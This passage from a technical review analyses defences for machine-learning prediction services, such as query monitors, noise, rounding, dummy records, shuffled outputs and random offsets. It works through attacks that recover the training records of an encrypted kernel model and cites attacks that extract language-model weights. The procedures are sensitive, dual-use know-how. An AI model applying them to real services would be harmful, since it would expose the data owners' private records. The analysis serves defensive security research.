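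Ko and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how the monitor worked. This attacker tested 2,500 images in parallel, so that two copies of the same image never fell within the same 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the monitor missed at least 92% of the attack queries, and the attacks succeeded about as often as without it. When the monitor compared each query with the last 100,000, the attacks' success rate fell back to between 50% and 52%, but the monitor also refused 5% to 6% of ordinary queries.

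An attacker can also avoid the monitor by sending queries slowly. Ko and colleagues consider a service that receives a million queries a day, or 200 batches of 5,000. At one query per batch, an attack that needs 50,000 queries would take 250 days, which they regard as impractical. At that rate, an attack that needs 168 queries would take less than a day.

The monitor also depends on attack queries resembling each other more than ordinary queries do. The kernel attack uses a varied collection of realistic images, and the ranked membership attack uses different photographs, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. With molecules, a monitor of this kind might instead flag chemists' ordinary queries as attacks, because chemists often work on a series of compounds that differ by one small change.

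In Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's encrypted service, the provider cannot inspect the queries. It can still count them, but a quota high enough to keep the service useful would probably allow 59 queries.

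## How much does adding noise help?

A provider can make each answer less exact instead of limiting how many answers a client gets. It can add random noise to the final prediction or, in a split protocol like Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's, to the intermediate distances the client receives. It can also round predictions or withhold confidence scores. An attacker can often make up for the lost precision with extra queries. The number needed depends on where the noise is added and whether the attacker can get fresh noise with each query.

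### Averaging the noise away

Suppose a service adds fresh, independent noise with standard deviation s to every answer. If an attacker sends the same query r times and averages the answers, the typical error falls to s/√r, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Reducing the error to t therefore takes (s/t)² queries. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries the attacker needs, but it also doubles the typical error for an honest customer, who sends each query once.

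*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) describes an attack of this kind on regression models. For a model with n features, the attacker repeats each of n + 1 independent queries, averages the answers, and works out the model from the averages. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) reports that such an attack worked through public APIs alone, even against noise meant to provide differential privacy. One proposed remedy is to add more noise as leakage accumulates, but this would also give worse answers to honest users who send many queries.

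For a kernel model, the effect of noise depends on how much the records overlap. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the predictions of the earlier models with one input feature, averaging 100 repeats of each of the two queries locates the single record at 2 with a typical error of 0.025. For the two overlapping records at 1 and 1.2, rounding errors of at most 0.005 were enough to put one of them half a lengthscale from its true position. Reducing the noise to a tenth of that, 0.0005, would take 40,000 repeats of each of the four queries. Noise on predictions could therefore be an obstacle when many records are similar, although Barzilai and colleagues did not test their attack against it.

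### Noise on distances

Noise on distances is much easier to overcome. The unit-vector attack on Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's protocol infers each feature by checking whether a distance is one less or one more than the distance from the zero vector. With noise of standard deviation 2 on every distance, a single comparison is wrong 36% of the time.

If the client repeats each query 225 times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

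2 × √(2/225) = 0.189

The true difference is 1 or −1, which is 5.3 standard deviations from zero, so the chance of misreading a feature is about 1 in 17 million. A thousand molecules with 167 features each have 167,000 features in total, so the risk of misreading at least one is about 1%. The attack takes 168 × 225 = 37,800 queries instead of 168. At the earlier rate of 38 seconds per query, that would take about 17 days.

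Repeating queries is inefficient because each answer helps with only one feature. The client can instead send about 450 different queries, chosen so that each feature appears in half of them and both features of any pair appear in a quarter. To read one feature, the client subtracts the average distance over the queries without it from the average over the 225 or so that contain it. The other features balance out, so the difference is −1 if the record has the feature and 1 if it does not. The standard deviation is again 0.189, but the client can use the same 450 answers for all 167 features. At 38 seconds each, the queries would take under five hours.

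The noise also makes the predictions worse. With the lengthscale of 11.03 that suited Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's molecules, a record at distance 30 has a similarity of 0.025 to the query. If noise changes the distance to 32, the similarity drops by 40%, to 0.015. At shorter distances, the same increase causes a smaller proportional drop but a larger absolute one. Moving a record from distance 11 to 13 lowers its similarity from 0.61 to 0.50, which can shift the prediction much more.

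In the example with three molecules, changing the distance to A from 1 to 2 lowers the prediction for 110000 from 1.12 to 0.43. Noise can also make the variance negative, which is impossible for a real variance. If the client submits A itself and noise changes the distance to B from 3 to 2, the variance is −0.09.

Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp acknowledge that noise affects the prediction, but they call adding it "a commonly used procedure in Gaussian process regression" that improves numerical performance. That procedure uses the noise term described earlier, which adds a constant to the diagonal of K, the table of similarities among the training records. This makes K easier to invert, but the client would still receive exact distances. Adding random noise to the distances instead changes the similarities between the query and the records, and does not make K easier to invert. The common use of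 the first procedure is therefore no evidence that noisy distances do little harm.

### Rounding and hidden scores

A rounded answer has the same error every time, so repeating the query doesn't help the client. But a client that can change the input gradually can look for the point where the rounded answer changes.

Suppose a service rounds its predictions to whole numbers, and its model has the single record at 2 with weight 3. The prediction rounds to 0 at an input of 0 and to 2 at an input of 1. By repeatedly halving the interval, the client can find in about 20 queries that the answer changes from 0 to 1 at 0.107 and from 1 to 2 at 0.823. At those inputs the true predictions must be 0.5 and 1.5, which gives two almost exact equations:

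x₁ = (0.107 + 0.823)/2 + ln(1.5/0.5)/(0.823 − 0.107) = 1.999

Even this severe rounding only raised the number of queries needed from 2 to about 20. A label is an extreme form of rounding, since it shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. The client can find points on the boundary from labels in the same way.

This search does not work directly on molecules described by yes/no features, because the client can't change those features gradually. Rounding may therefore protect such a model better, but adding fresh noise before rounding would weaken that protection. For example, a prediction of 1.119 always rounds to 1. If the service first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rounded answers vary, and the client can average about 3,300 of them to recover the original prediction with a typical error of 0.01.

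Experiments on other models also suggest that rounding is a weak defence. Hou, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *ML Defense*, cite earlier work in which coarser scores failed to stop membership inference or model extraction. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that copied neural networks by comparing their outputs for almost identical inputs. Rounding hid the tiny differences between those outputs, but an adapted version of the attack took larger steps between inputs and recovered the models.

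### One stored answer per query

A provider can stop a client from averaging out the noise by storing its answer to each query and returning that answer whenever the query is repeated. The client can still look for different queries that reveal the same information.

Researchers have shown this with databases that return noisy counts. Diffix, a system for querying private databases, used "sticky" noise that stayed the same when a user repeated a query. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) got around this by using different queries to test the same fact, so that each answer had different noise. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) split a group in two and added the two noisy counts. Each new way of splitting the group gives another estimate of the same total, which the attacker can average with the others.

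A prediction service with continuous inputs has a similar problem. With the squared exponential kernel, moving a query by a thousandth of a lengthscale changes its similarity to any record by at most about 0.0006. The client can therefore average out the noise over many nearly identical queries without repeating one. Storing answers would not stop the attack with 450 distances either, because all its queries are different. In an encrypted service, the provider can't tell when a client repeats a query.

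### Noise that depends on the queries

A provider can also correlate the noise in different answers so that it does not cancel when a client averages them. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analysed how well this prevents model copying. They measured harm to customers as U, the average squared change to the answers, and protection as the average squared error of the attacker's copy. The table shows how that error depends on the number of queries, n, ignoring constant factors.

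| Attacker's method | Change to the answers | Error of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | None | at most n^(−2α/d) |
| Nearest neighbours | Independent noise | (U/n)^(2α/(d+2α)) |
| Nearest neighbours | Same constant added to all | U |
| Any | Independent noise | (U/n)^(2α/(d+2α)) |
| Any | Long-range correlated noise | (U/n)^(2α/(d+2α)) + U/n^γ |
| Polynomial regression | None | 0 once n is large enough |
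| Polynomial regression | Independent noise | U/n |
| Polynomial regression | Same constant added to all | U |

Here d is the number of input features, and α, which is at most 1, describes how smooth the model is. The results for noise assume that U is not extremely small. Correlated noise is "long-range" if the correlation between two answers k places apart falls off slowly, like 1/k^γ with γ between 0 and 1.

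With independent noise, the copy's error shrinks towards zero as the attacker sends more queries. Long-range correlation in the noise slows this a lot. If γ is 0.1, even a million queries reduce the last term only to a quarter of U. Correlated noise works best when the attacker submits all queries at once, because the provider can then give similar inputs similar noise. If queries arrive one at a time and need immediate answers, the provider can correlate the noise only in order of arrival, and the attacker may learn faster.

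Wang and colleagues also designed a defence called Order Disguise against an attacker who uses polynomial regression, fitting curves of several degrees and choosing one by a statistical criterion. After receiving a complete batch of queries, the provider adds to its answers a polynomial of a higher degree, k, than its own model. This leads the attacker to choose the higher degree, and the resulting curve predicts badly on new inputs. The theorem shows that the copy's error can exceed U by a factor that grows without limit as n increases.

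The tests used the model (2x − 1)² and batches of 20 to 500 queries. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to copy the model essentially perfectly. In the main test, the changes to the answers were about as large as the answers, which few paying customers would accept. Order Disguise was the only defence tested that caused a larger error in the copy than in the answers.

However, a client who knows how Order Disguise works can undo it. The algorithm adds no secret randomness, so once the provider has chosen k and U, the change depends only on the client's queries. The client fits a curve of degree k, which matches the answers exactly. The provider's model has no xᵏ term, so the size of the fitted curve's xᵏ term reveals the size of the change. The client can then calculate the entire change and subtract it.

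Wang and colleagues leave the protection of training data to future work, but their results are relevant because an exact copy of a kernel model contains its training records. If an attacker can make an increasingly accurate copy despite independent noise, they may also be able to locate the records more and more accurately.

However, a bad copy can still contain every record. Adding the same constant to every answer makes the copy wrong everywhere and scores well in the table, but it would barely slow an attack on a squared exponential model. The model's prediction is almost zero far from all the records, so a query there returns the constant. The attacker could also treat the constant as one more unknown, in addition to the 168,000 in the example with 1,000 molecules.

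The same weakness may affect their defence for classifiers, Misleading Shift, which raises the score of the most common class in a batch. They tested it on a hate-speech detector that the provider had trained on about 160,000 comments. Without a defence, an attacker could train a copy with 90% of the detector's performance using 1,000 queries, which would cost $10 at their assumed price of a cent per query. Randomly shuffling the scores in some answers made little difference, but Misleading Shift made the copy put almost every comment in the same class. The defence adds a constant to the logarithm of one class's probability before rescaling, so an attacker with a few correctly labelled comments might be able to estimate the shift and remove it.

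### Measured defences against membership inference

*Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Their defence adds noise to the raw class scores and the loss before the client sees them. It reduced the AUC of the strongest attack on one of the models from 0.995 to 0.623, where 0.5 is chance. MemGuard, a 2019 defence that adjusts scores to mislead membership classifiers, reduced the same AUC to 0.777.

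The service chooses each label before adding the noise, so its accuracy does not change, but the scores become much less useful to customers. The strongest setting added noise with a standard deviation of 10. If a model gives one of two classes a probability of 99%, the raw scores differ by 4.6, and noise of this size reverses their order in 37% of answers.

The starting AUC may also exaggerate the problem. Attacks that used the scores without the loss had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52. An attacker who knows the correct label can normally calculate the loss from the scores, so it is surprising that adding the loss made the attack almost perfect. The reported losses are also strange. The same model's median loss was about 6.6, which corresponds to a confidence of roughly 0.1% in the correct label, even though the model was usually right.

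*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025) proposes DynaNoise, which adds more noise when the model is more confident. It then divides the noisy scores by a fixed number, the temperature, to make the resulting probabilities less extreme. The paper compares DynaNoise with several defences, including HAMP, which makes a model less confident during training and again when it answers. The attack columns show the percentage of membership guesses that were correct, where chance is 50%.

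| Data | Defence | Model accuracy | Shadow-model attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | None | 78.8% | 63.9% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | MemGuard | 78.8% | 61.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | HAMP | 74.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | DynaNoise | 78.1% | 50.5% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet-10 photographs | None | 79.6% | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| ImageNet-10 photographs | DynaNoise | 79.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
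| SST-2 film reviews | None | 86.4% | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| SST-2 film reviews | DynaNoise | 86.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

DynaNoise lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. Measured by the average success rate of attacks, it worked well on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews but much less well on ImageNet-10. An average can hide an attack that identifies a few members of the training set with near certainty.

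The attackers in these tests also did not adapt to the defence. They trained their shadow models without it, and one of the simpler attacks still flagged only records with confidence above 90%, even though the defence generally lowers confidence. Changing the temperature affected the attacks more clearly than changing the amount of noise. An attacker who knew the temperature could reverse the temperature change, so the results may overstate the protection. Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that an attacker could average out the noise with repeated or similar queries, and they suggest storing answers or limiting queries.

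### Why labels remain a problem

Neither defence protects against attacks that use only labels. The service that Liao and colleagues propose returns the same labels with or without the noise, so the noise has no effect on these attacks. Forough and Haddadi state that DynaNoise does not defend against them either. Hiding the scores completely has the same limitation.

To interfere with such an attack, the provider has to return some wrong labels. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, independently flipping fewer than half of the labels leaves the copying error after n queries proportional to 1/n, just as with no defence. The attacker may need several times as many queries to reach the same error.

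An older approach, *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019), randomly flips labels only near the boundary between two classes, where they are most useful to someone copying the model. It stores each altered answer in case the query is repeated. To test whether a query is near the boundary, the service changes each feature up and down by a set amount and checks whether the label changes. This can take 226 extra predictions per query for the paper's mushroom data, which has 113 features.

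In the main experiments, the service kept the correct label for 53.5% of queries near the boundary and flipped the rest. This reduced agreement between the attacker's copy and the original model on those queries by up to 12 percentage points. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, more than 80% of the service's answers were still correct after 20,000 attack queries. Zheng and colleagues' method protected the boundary 5% to 7% better than flipping labels everywhere at a rate that gave the same overall protection.

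The formal guarantee compares only two answers at a time, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that an attacker can't find the boundary within the protected zone, no matter how many queries it sends. If an attacker sends about 1,100 different queries from a small region on one side of the boundary, a majority vote of the answers identifies the correct label with 99% confidence. Storing answers does not prevent this, because the attacker never repeats a query.

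### Attackers who know about the defence

Recent work on copying models also finds that tests of noise defences often use attackers who don't adapt. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines defences that change a language model's output to make it less useful for training a copy. Several major providers use them. OpenAI, for example, shows summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. The paper finds that researchers have tested these defences against a narrow range of attackers. In a 2026 experiment it cites, the attacker gave more weight to the outputs that seemed most useful for training, and the defences were much less effective than ordinary tests had suggested.

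*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) studies systems that predict costs and return the best decision, and one of its tests is recommending short videos. Its defence changes some decisions near the boundary between options. The paper proves a lower bound on the attacker's average error, but only for attackers who treat the altered decisions as the best ones. It leaves attackers who account for the defence to future work.

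For some tasks, no kind of noise can keep an answer both accurate and private. Gaucher and colleagues consider a provider that publishes an estimate of a population's average, based on n records. Each record has d features, and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within the population. The attacker knows the true average and has a candidate record. For each feature, the attacker multiplies the estimate's error by the candidate's difference from the true average, then adds up the products.

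If the candidate is not in the data, the total is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of about α√d, where α is the estimate's typical error per feature. For records in the data, the total averages about d/n. This is true however the provider adds noise, because the provider does not know the true average and can't reliably choose an error that hides the records. If there are more features than records and α is well below √d/n, the attack will very probably identify at least one member, with a false-positive rate of at most 1/(2n).

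With 100 records of 10,000 features, √d/n is 1. Ignoring constant factors, the provider would have to publish an average whose error is as large as the usual difference between individuals, which is ten times the error of the plain average. Noise of about this size can come with a proved guarantee if the provider adds it in the right way. The theorem does not apply to the example with 1,000 molecules, which have only 167 features each. It also covers only published averages, not the predictions of a kernel model.

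## Do dummy records, shuffled outputs and random offsets hide the training data?

Besides noise, Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp suggest three ways to obscure the distances that clients of their encrypted protocol receive. The server can mix made-up dummy records with the real ones, return the distances in random order, or add a random offset to each distance and cancel its effect later. They write that these precautions significantly increase the number of predictions an attack needs, but they did not measure how much protection any of them gives. The attacks described below follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in it.

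### Dummy records

If the company with three molecules adds 110000 as a dummy, the client receives four distances and sends back four similarities. The server discards the dummy's similarity and calculates the prediction from the other three, so the prediction is as accurate as before. However, the server also has to compute a distance to every dummy. In Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's test, computing Hamming distances took 32 of the 38 seconds. Their encryption can process many records at once, so a few dummies might add no time, but thousands probably would.

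The dummies are meant to hide how many real records there are. The unit-vector attack still recovers every row, real or dummy, and the client then has to separate them. It can submit each row and check the variance, which is 0 at the three real molecules and 0.10 at the dummy 110000. A dummy further from the real molecules is even easier to spot, such as 000101, where the variance is 0.88.

This test can fail if the model has a noise term, because the dips in variance can then merge. The predictions provide a more reliable test. A client who knows all the rows can use the predictions to solve for each row's weight, and the dummies' weights will be zero because the server ignores them. With 1,000 real molecules and 1,000 dummies, about 2,000 independent predictions are enough to find every weight, so the dummies roughly double the number of predictions an attacker needs.

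A client that sends false similarities does not even need to know the rows. If it sends a column with a single 1 in a dummy's position, both returned numbers are zero.

The dummies also have to look like molecules. In Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's data, about 99.9% of molecule pairs have 35 to 105 of the 167 features between them. A pair of random rows would have about 125, so a chemist could recognise random dummies without sending more queries.

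### Training on made-up records

The provider could instead keep the dummies in the model, so that the variance falls to 0 for them too, but this changes the predictions. If the dummy 110000 has a made-up target of −1, the prediction for that molecule drops from 1.12 to −1, and predictions for similar molecules also change.

The provider could avoid this by using the model's own prediction, 1.119, as the dummy's target. The dummy then gets a weight of zero and no predicted value changes. However, the model's output now shows zero uncertainty for a molecule that nobody has measured, and the zero weight still identifies the dummy.

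Zhang, He and Lee (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation*, tested two ways of altering the training data of neural networks. The first adds random noise to sensitive records. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they changed a third of the pixels in each selected image. Accuracy fell by 2% when they altered half the images and by 5% when they altered all of them.

This kind of noise also reduced the accuracy of a membership attack from 80–90% to 50–65%. In one test, the attack flagged 44% of members instead of 100%, and 26% of non-members instead of 31%. The attacker had trained its shadow models on clean images, so an attacker who knew about the noise might have done better.

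The second method adds new records. For each sensitive group, Zhang and colleagues added photographic negatives of the original images and gave them the same labels. In a face recogniser trained on 40 people, adding one negative per photograph made the faces reconstructed by a model inversion attack almost unrecognisable, without making the model less accurate.

They also tested an attacker who examines a model's parameters to tell whether the provider trained it on a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The attacker recognised 99% of the models trained on that collection when the training data contained no negatives. This fell to 14% when there were a quarter as many negatives as originals, and to 4% when there were equal numbers. Here too, the attacker had learned from models trained without negatives.

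These results probably do not carry over to kernel methods. Model inversion produces an average image, which negatives distort. A kernel sum has a separate term for each record, so an attacker could recover both the originals and the negatives. A molecule's negative would differ from it in all 167 features. With the lengthscale of 11.03 that suited Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's molecules, the similarity between the two would be about 10⁻⁵⁰. The negative would therefore have practically no effect on predictions near the real molecule, and an attacker who recovered both would see that they were opposites.

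Made-up records can even carry real data out of a company. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies a dishonest supplier of training software. The software runs on the company's data but has no way to send anything out. It adds synthetic images to the training set, with labels that encode secret data in binary. Once the company opens the model to queries, the supplier regenerates the same images, submits them, and reads the secret data from the labels the model returns.

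With two classes, each label carries one bit. A gender classifier trained this way leaked 17 complete photographs of faces through a service that returned only labels, and its accuracy was almost the same as a normal model's. The attack works because large networks can memorise arbitrary labels without getting worse at their main task. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same ability when they add negatives.

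A kernel model without a noise term would carry even more information, about 20 bits for each dummy target with six decimals. A provider that trains on dummy records should therefore not let software it does not trust choose their targets.

### Shuffled distances

Shuffling should add little work for the server, which only has to store the order and put the similarities back in place. If the server uses the same order for every query, though, shuffling hides nothing, because the client can follow the third distance, for example, from one answer to the next and recover a record from it.

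Returning the distances in a fresh order for each query makes this harder, but their total still reveals how many records have a given feature. From 000000, the distances to the three molecules are 2, 3 and 5 in some order, for a total of 10. From 100000, they are 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. Each record with the first feature lowers the total by 1 and each record without it raises the total by 1, so a fall of 1 means that two of the three have it. With 168 queries, a client can work out how many of a company's molecules have each of the 167 features, which might reveal what kind of compounds it is working on.

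Shuffling does not prevent membership inference either. If the list contains a zero, the submitted row is in the training set.

The client can also find records that it did not already have, by watching only the smallest distance in each list. It starts from any input and flips one feature at a time. If the smallest distance goes down, the client keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it. A search from 000000 takes four queries:

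| Query | Distances, in any order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 2, 3, 5 | Start |
| 100000 | 2, 3, 4 | Undo |
| 010000 | 1, 2, 6 | Keep |
| 011000 | 0, 3, 5 | Keep: this is a record |

One pass through the features always ends with the query matching its nearest record in every position. If flipping a feature lowers the smallest distance, all the records that are now nearest have the new value of that feature. Otherwise, all the nearest records have the old value.

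The client can then calculate the distance from any query to the record it has found and remove that distance from the list, so the next search leads to a different record. Recovering n records of d features takes at most dn + 1 queries, or 167,001 for 1,000 molecules. Fresh shuffling therefore makes this attack take about a thousand times as many queries as the original 168, although a better method might need fewer. The arithmetic is still simple, and the search cannot get stuck.

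### A whole record in one number

The Euclidean version of the protocol is much weaker. It accepts numbers other than 0 and 1, and the server cannot check the client's input because it is encrypted. This lets a client choose a query that gives a different distance for every possible record.

Suppose the client submits (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32). The squared distance to a record of all zeros is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. If the record has a 1 where the query has q, that position contributes (q − 1)² instead of q², which lowers the total by 2q − 1. For the six positions, these reductions are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. Each is larger than the sum of those before it, so no two different records give the same total.

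| Squared distance received | 1,365 minus the distance | Only possible sum | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,330 | 35 | 1 + 3 + 31 | 110010 |
| 1,355 | 10 | 3 + 7 | 011000 |
| 1,248 | 117 | 1 + 7 + 15 + 31 + 63 | 101111 |

A single query exposes every record, and the order of the distances makes no difference.

The attack depends on how large a number the service can handle. With 167 features stored as 0 and 1, the sums in the third column can reach about 2¹⁶⁸, which has 51 digits. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp represent a large number by its remainders after division by several primes of about 10,000. They do not say how many primes they used, but thirteen would cover this range. The squared distances are far larger, but their remainders are enough, because the client can calculate its own query's contribution and subtract it.

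If the range is smaller, the client can read a few features at a time and enter 0.5 for the others, since 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. It would then have to match up the pieces of each record, perhaps by including some of the same features in every query. The Hamming version computes on single bits, so powers of two do not work there.

### Attacks on shuffling in other systems

Researchers have broken similar uses of shuffling in encrypted neural networks. These networks alternate between linear steps, which run fairly quickly under encryption, and nonlinear steps, which run slowly. The nonlinear steps account for 75% to 90% of the total delay, according to *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some systems therefore let the client do these steps without encryption, much as Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp let the client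 apply the kernel. This makes prediction tens of times faster, but the client sees intermediate values, so the server shuffles them.

The attacks that researchers published in 2026 do not guess the order of shuffled data, although the usual argument for shuffling is that nobody could guess it. *PermLLM* (2024), a system for private use of language models, shuffles tables with at least 32 rows. There are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to order 32 rows, and the paper concludes that the chance of guessing correctly is negligible.

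In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) attacked a system called SAFHIRE by submitting the zero vector and the unit vectors, the same queries that expose the records in Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's protocol. For each unit vector, the system returns the numbers from one column of a layer's weight table, in random order. With 5,712 queries, they recovered the values in every column of a 21-layer image classifier without error, even when the system used a new order for every query.

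The attack reveals which values a column contains but not their positions. Similarly, a client of the kernel service learns that the distances are 2, 3 and 4 but not which is which. The column values were still enough to tell apart 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points.

Encryption also adds noise to SAFHIRE's answers. Decryption works only if this noise is less than half a rounding step, so the client can remove it by rounding. Kim and Lee tested what would happen if the provider added more. With 100 times as much noise, the attack still identified all 20 networks, and the classifier's accuracy remained at 82.2%. With 1,000 times as much, the attack identified only one, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. Averaging five repeats of each query then reduced the attacker's mean error from 0.92 to 0.38.

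Li and colleagues attacked language models with a client that follows the protocol and submits the same prompt repeatedly. Each answer contains the same numbers in a new order, except for tiny random errors in the last digit from the encrypted calculation. The client matches each number with the closest one in another answer, and more than 98% of these matches were correct. It can then solve linear equations for the model's weights.

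The attack took about 33,000 queries for one small model and 49,000 for another, at an estimated cost of about a dollar. The stolen copies predicted text noticeably worse than the originals, but up to six minutes of further training made them nearly as good. Li and colleagues say the recovered weights become less accurate as models get larger, and they tested only small models.

Nearly identical queries also work against a kernel service that accepts decimals. From 000000, the squared Euclidean distances to the three molecules are 2, 3 and 5. If the client changes the first entry to 0.01, they become 2.0001, 2.9801 and 4.9801. The client can easily match the two lists and see that the second and third distances fell, which means those records have the first feature. With 1,000 molecules, many would be equally far from the zero vector, so the client would start instead from a row of irregular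 decimals whose distance to each molecule is different. It could then read all the records in 168 queries, even if the service reshuffled its outputs every time.

*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third attack, which makes the shuffled items identical. The attack targets KV-Cloak, which protects the intermediate values that a language model stores while it processes a user's text. KV-Cloak transforms blocks of these values with secret tables of numbers and shuffles the rows. If the attacker submits one word repeatedly, all the rows in a block are the same before KV-Cloak adds a marker to one of them. Shuffling then changes only the marker's position, so a block of b rows has b possible forms instead of b! (b × (b − 1) × … × 1).

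Yi and colleagues compared these forms to work out the secret tables, then used the tables to recover the words in other users' text. They tested 3,000 real prompts and recovered every word in the protected blocks, though a separate step had to guess the word order. They found the same weakness in *PermLLM*. Replacing the secret tables regularly would stop an attacker from using recovered tables on later requests.

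### Random offsets

An offset hides the distance itself. The server adds a random whole number c to the squared distance before it sends the result. The client, who does not know c, applies the kernel as usual:

exp(−(d² + c) / 2l²) = exp(−d² / 2l²) × exp(−c / 2l²)

The server then multiplies the encrypted result by exp(c/2l²) to recover the correct similarity. The squared distance between the query 110000 and molecule A is 1, and the lengthscale is 2. With an offset of 7, the client receives 8 and returns exp(−1) = 0.3679. The server multiplies this by exp(7/8) = 2.3989 and gets 0.8825, the same similarity as before.

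This works because the exponential function turns addition into multiplication. With the kernel 1/(1 + d²), the client would return 1/9 instead of the correct 1/2, and the server could not work out that it had to multiply by 4.5 without knowing the distance. The Laplace kernel is also an exponential, so an offset works if the server adds it to the distance instead of the squared distance.

The server has to choose a new offset for every record and every query. Suppose it always adds 40 to molecule A's distance. With Euclidean distances, the client receives 43 for the zero vector and 42 for the first unit vector. The drop of 1 shows that A has the first feature, even if the client doesn't know the offset. Using one offset for all the records in an answer also leaks information, because the client can cancel it by subtracting one distance from another.

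Fresh offsets take more work to remove. If they range from 0 to 99, the client can repeat a query until the offset for each record has been 0 at least once. Each record's smallest answer is then its true squared distance. After r repeats, the chance that a particular record has never had an offset of 0 is 0.99ʳ. Reading 1,000 molecules requires 168,000 distances. Repeating each query about 1,660 times reduces the risk of any mistake to 1% and takes about 279,000 queries in total. Averaging over many different queries, as with noisy distances, would take about 94,000.

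These figures assume a fixed order and squared Euclidean distances, which for yes/no features are whole numbers from 0 to 167. The same offsets would be almost useless for squared Hamming distances, because the possible values are much further apart. If the client receives 950, for example, the Hamming distance must be 30, because 29 gives at most 841 + 99 = 940 and 31 gives at least 961.

The provider could use larger offsets, but they make the predictions less accurate. The client has to round each similarity before encrypting it, and the server's correction multiplies the rounding error along with the similarity. The table uses the lengthscale of 3.81 that Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp found best for Euclidean distances.

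| Largest offset | Repeats of each query to find the smallest value | Largest multiplication of the rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1,660 | 30 |
| 300 | 5,000 | 31,000 |
| 1,000 | 16,600 | 10¹⁵ |

The attacker's work grows in proportion to the range of the offsets, but the error in the similarities grows exponentially. If the client sends six decimals, an offset of 99 can change a similarity by at most 0.000015, while an offset of 300 can change it by 0.016. With an offset of 1,000, even a perfect similarity of 1 shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁵, which rounds to zero, so the record drops out of the prediction.

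Sending more decimals would fix this but slow down the encrypted calculation. The variance formula multiplies similarities, so 15 extra digits in each become 30 in the product, which would take about eight more primes. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp write that offsets can completely obscure the distances for a small sacrifice in speed, but they do not discuss precision or repeated queries.

### Masks that wrap around

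A random number can hide a value perfectly if the arithmetic wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Luo and colleagues give an example in which numbers wrap around at 32. To hide the number 5, its owner picks a random number, say 6, and gives it to one server. The other server gets 31, because 6 + 31 = 37, which wraps around to 5. If every random number from 0 to 31 is equally likely, neither server learns anything from its own part, even if the owner hides the same value thousands of times with a new random number each time.

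A kernel service cannot simply use such a mask as its offset. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 100, the squared distance is 1 and the mask is 99. The client receives 0 and returns a similarity of 1. The server cannot detect the wraparound, because it depends on the distance. With a lengthscale of 2, the server would multiply the similarity by exp(99/8), about 240,000, instead of by 0.8825.

*Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (2015) describes an earlier design that has this problem. One server adds a random number to each encrypted squared distance, and a second server decrypts the sum and applies the kernel. The random number can be anything up to the encryption scheme's limit, which usually has hundreds of digits. This hides the distance very well, but the kernel of such a large sum is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic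 would round it to zero.

Luo and colleagues avoid wrapping by limiting the range of the random number, so their method can occasionally reveal something about an extreme value. Their two servers see the masked value, but the client does not. In Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's service, the client receives the masked distances and can request as many as its quota allows.

### Using all the measures together

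The table shows roughly how many queries a client needs to recover the features of 1,000 molecules if it submits only zeros and ones.

| Protection | Client's method | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unit vectors | 168 |
| 1,000 dummies | Unit vectors, then solving for the weights | 2,000 |
| Fresh offsets from 0 to 99 | Averaging over different queries | 94,000 |
| Fresh shuffling | Following the smallest distance | 167,000 |
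| No distances returned | Solving for the records from predictions | 169,000 |

The measures are stronger together. With fresh shuffling and fresh offsets, the client can still search for the nearest record, but it has to repeat each query about 970 times to be 99% sure of finding it. Finding one molecule therefore takes about 163,000 queries, and that molecule might be a dummy.

At that point the client might do better to ignore the distances and work from the predictions. The combined measures could be useful against an honest-but-curious client because they replace an easy calculation with a difficult search that may fail.

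These defenses do much less against a dishonest client of the Euclidean version. If the client submits (64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048) instead of starting from 1, the totals for different records are at least 127 apart, so an offset of up to 99 cannot make one record look like another. The order of the outputs still doesn't matter. One query reveals every row, including the dummies. For 167 features, this takes 14 primes instead of 13.

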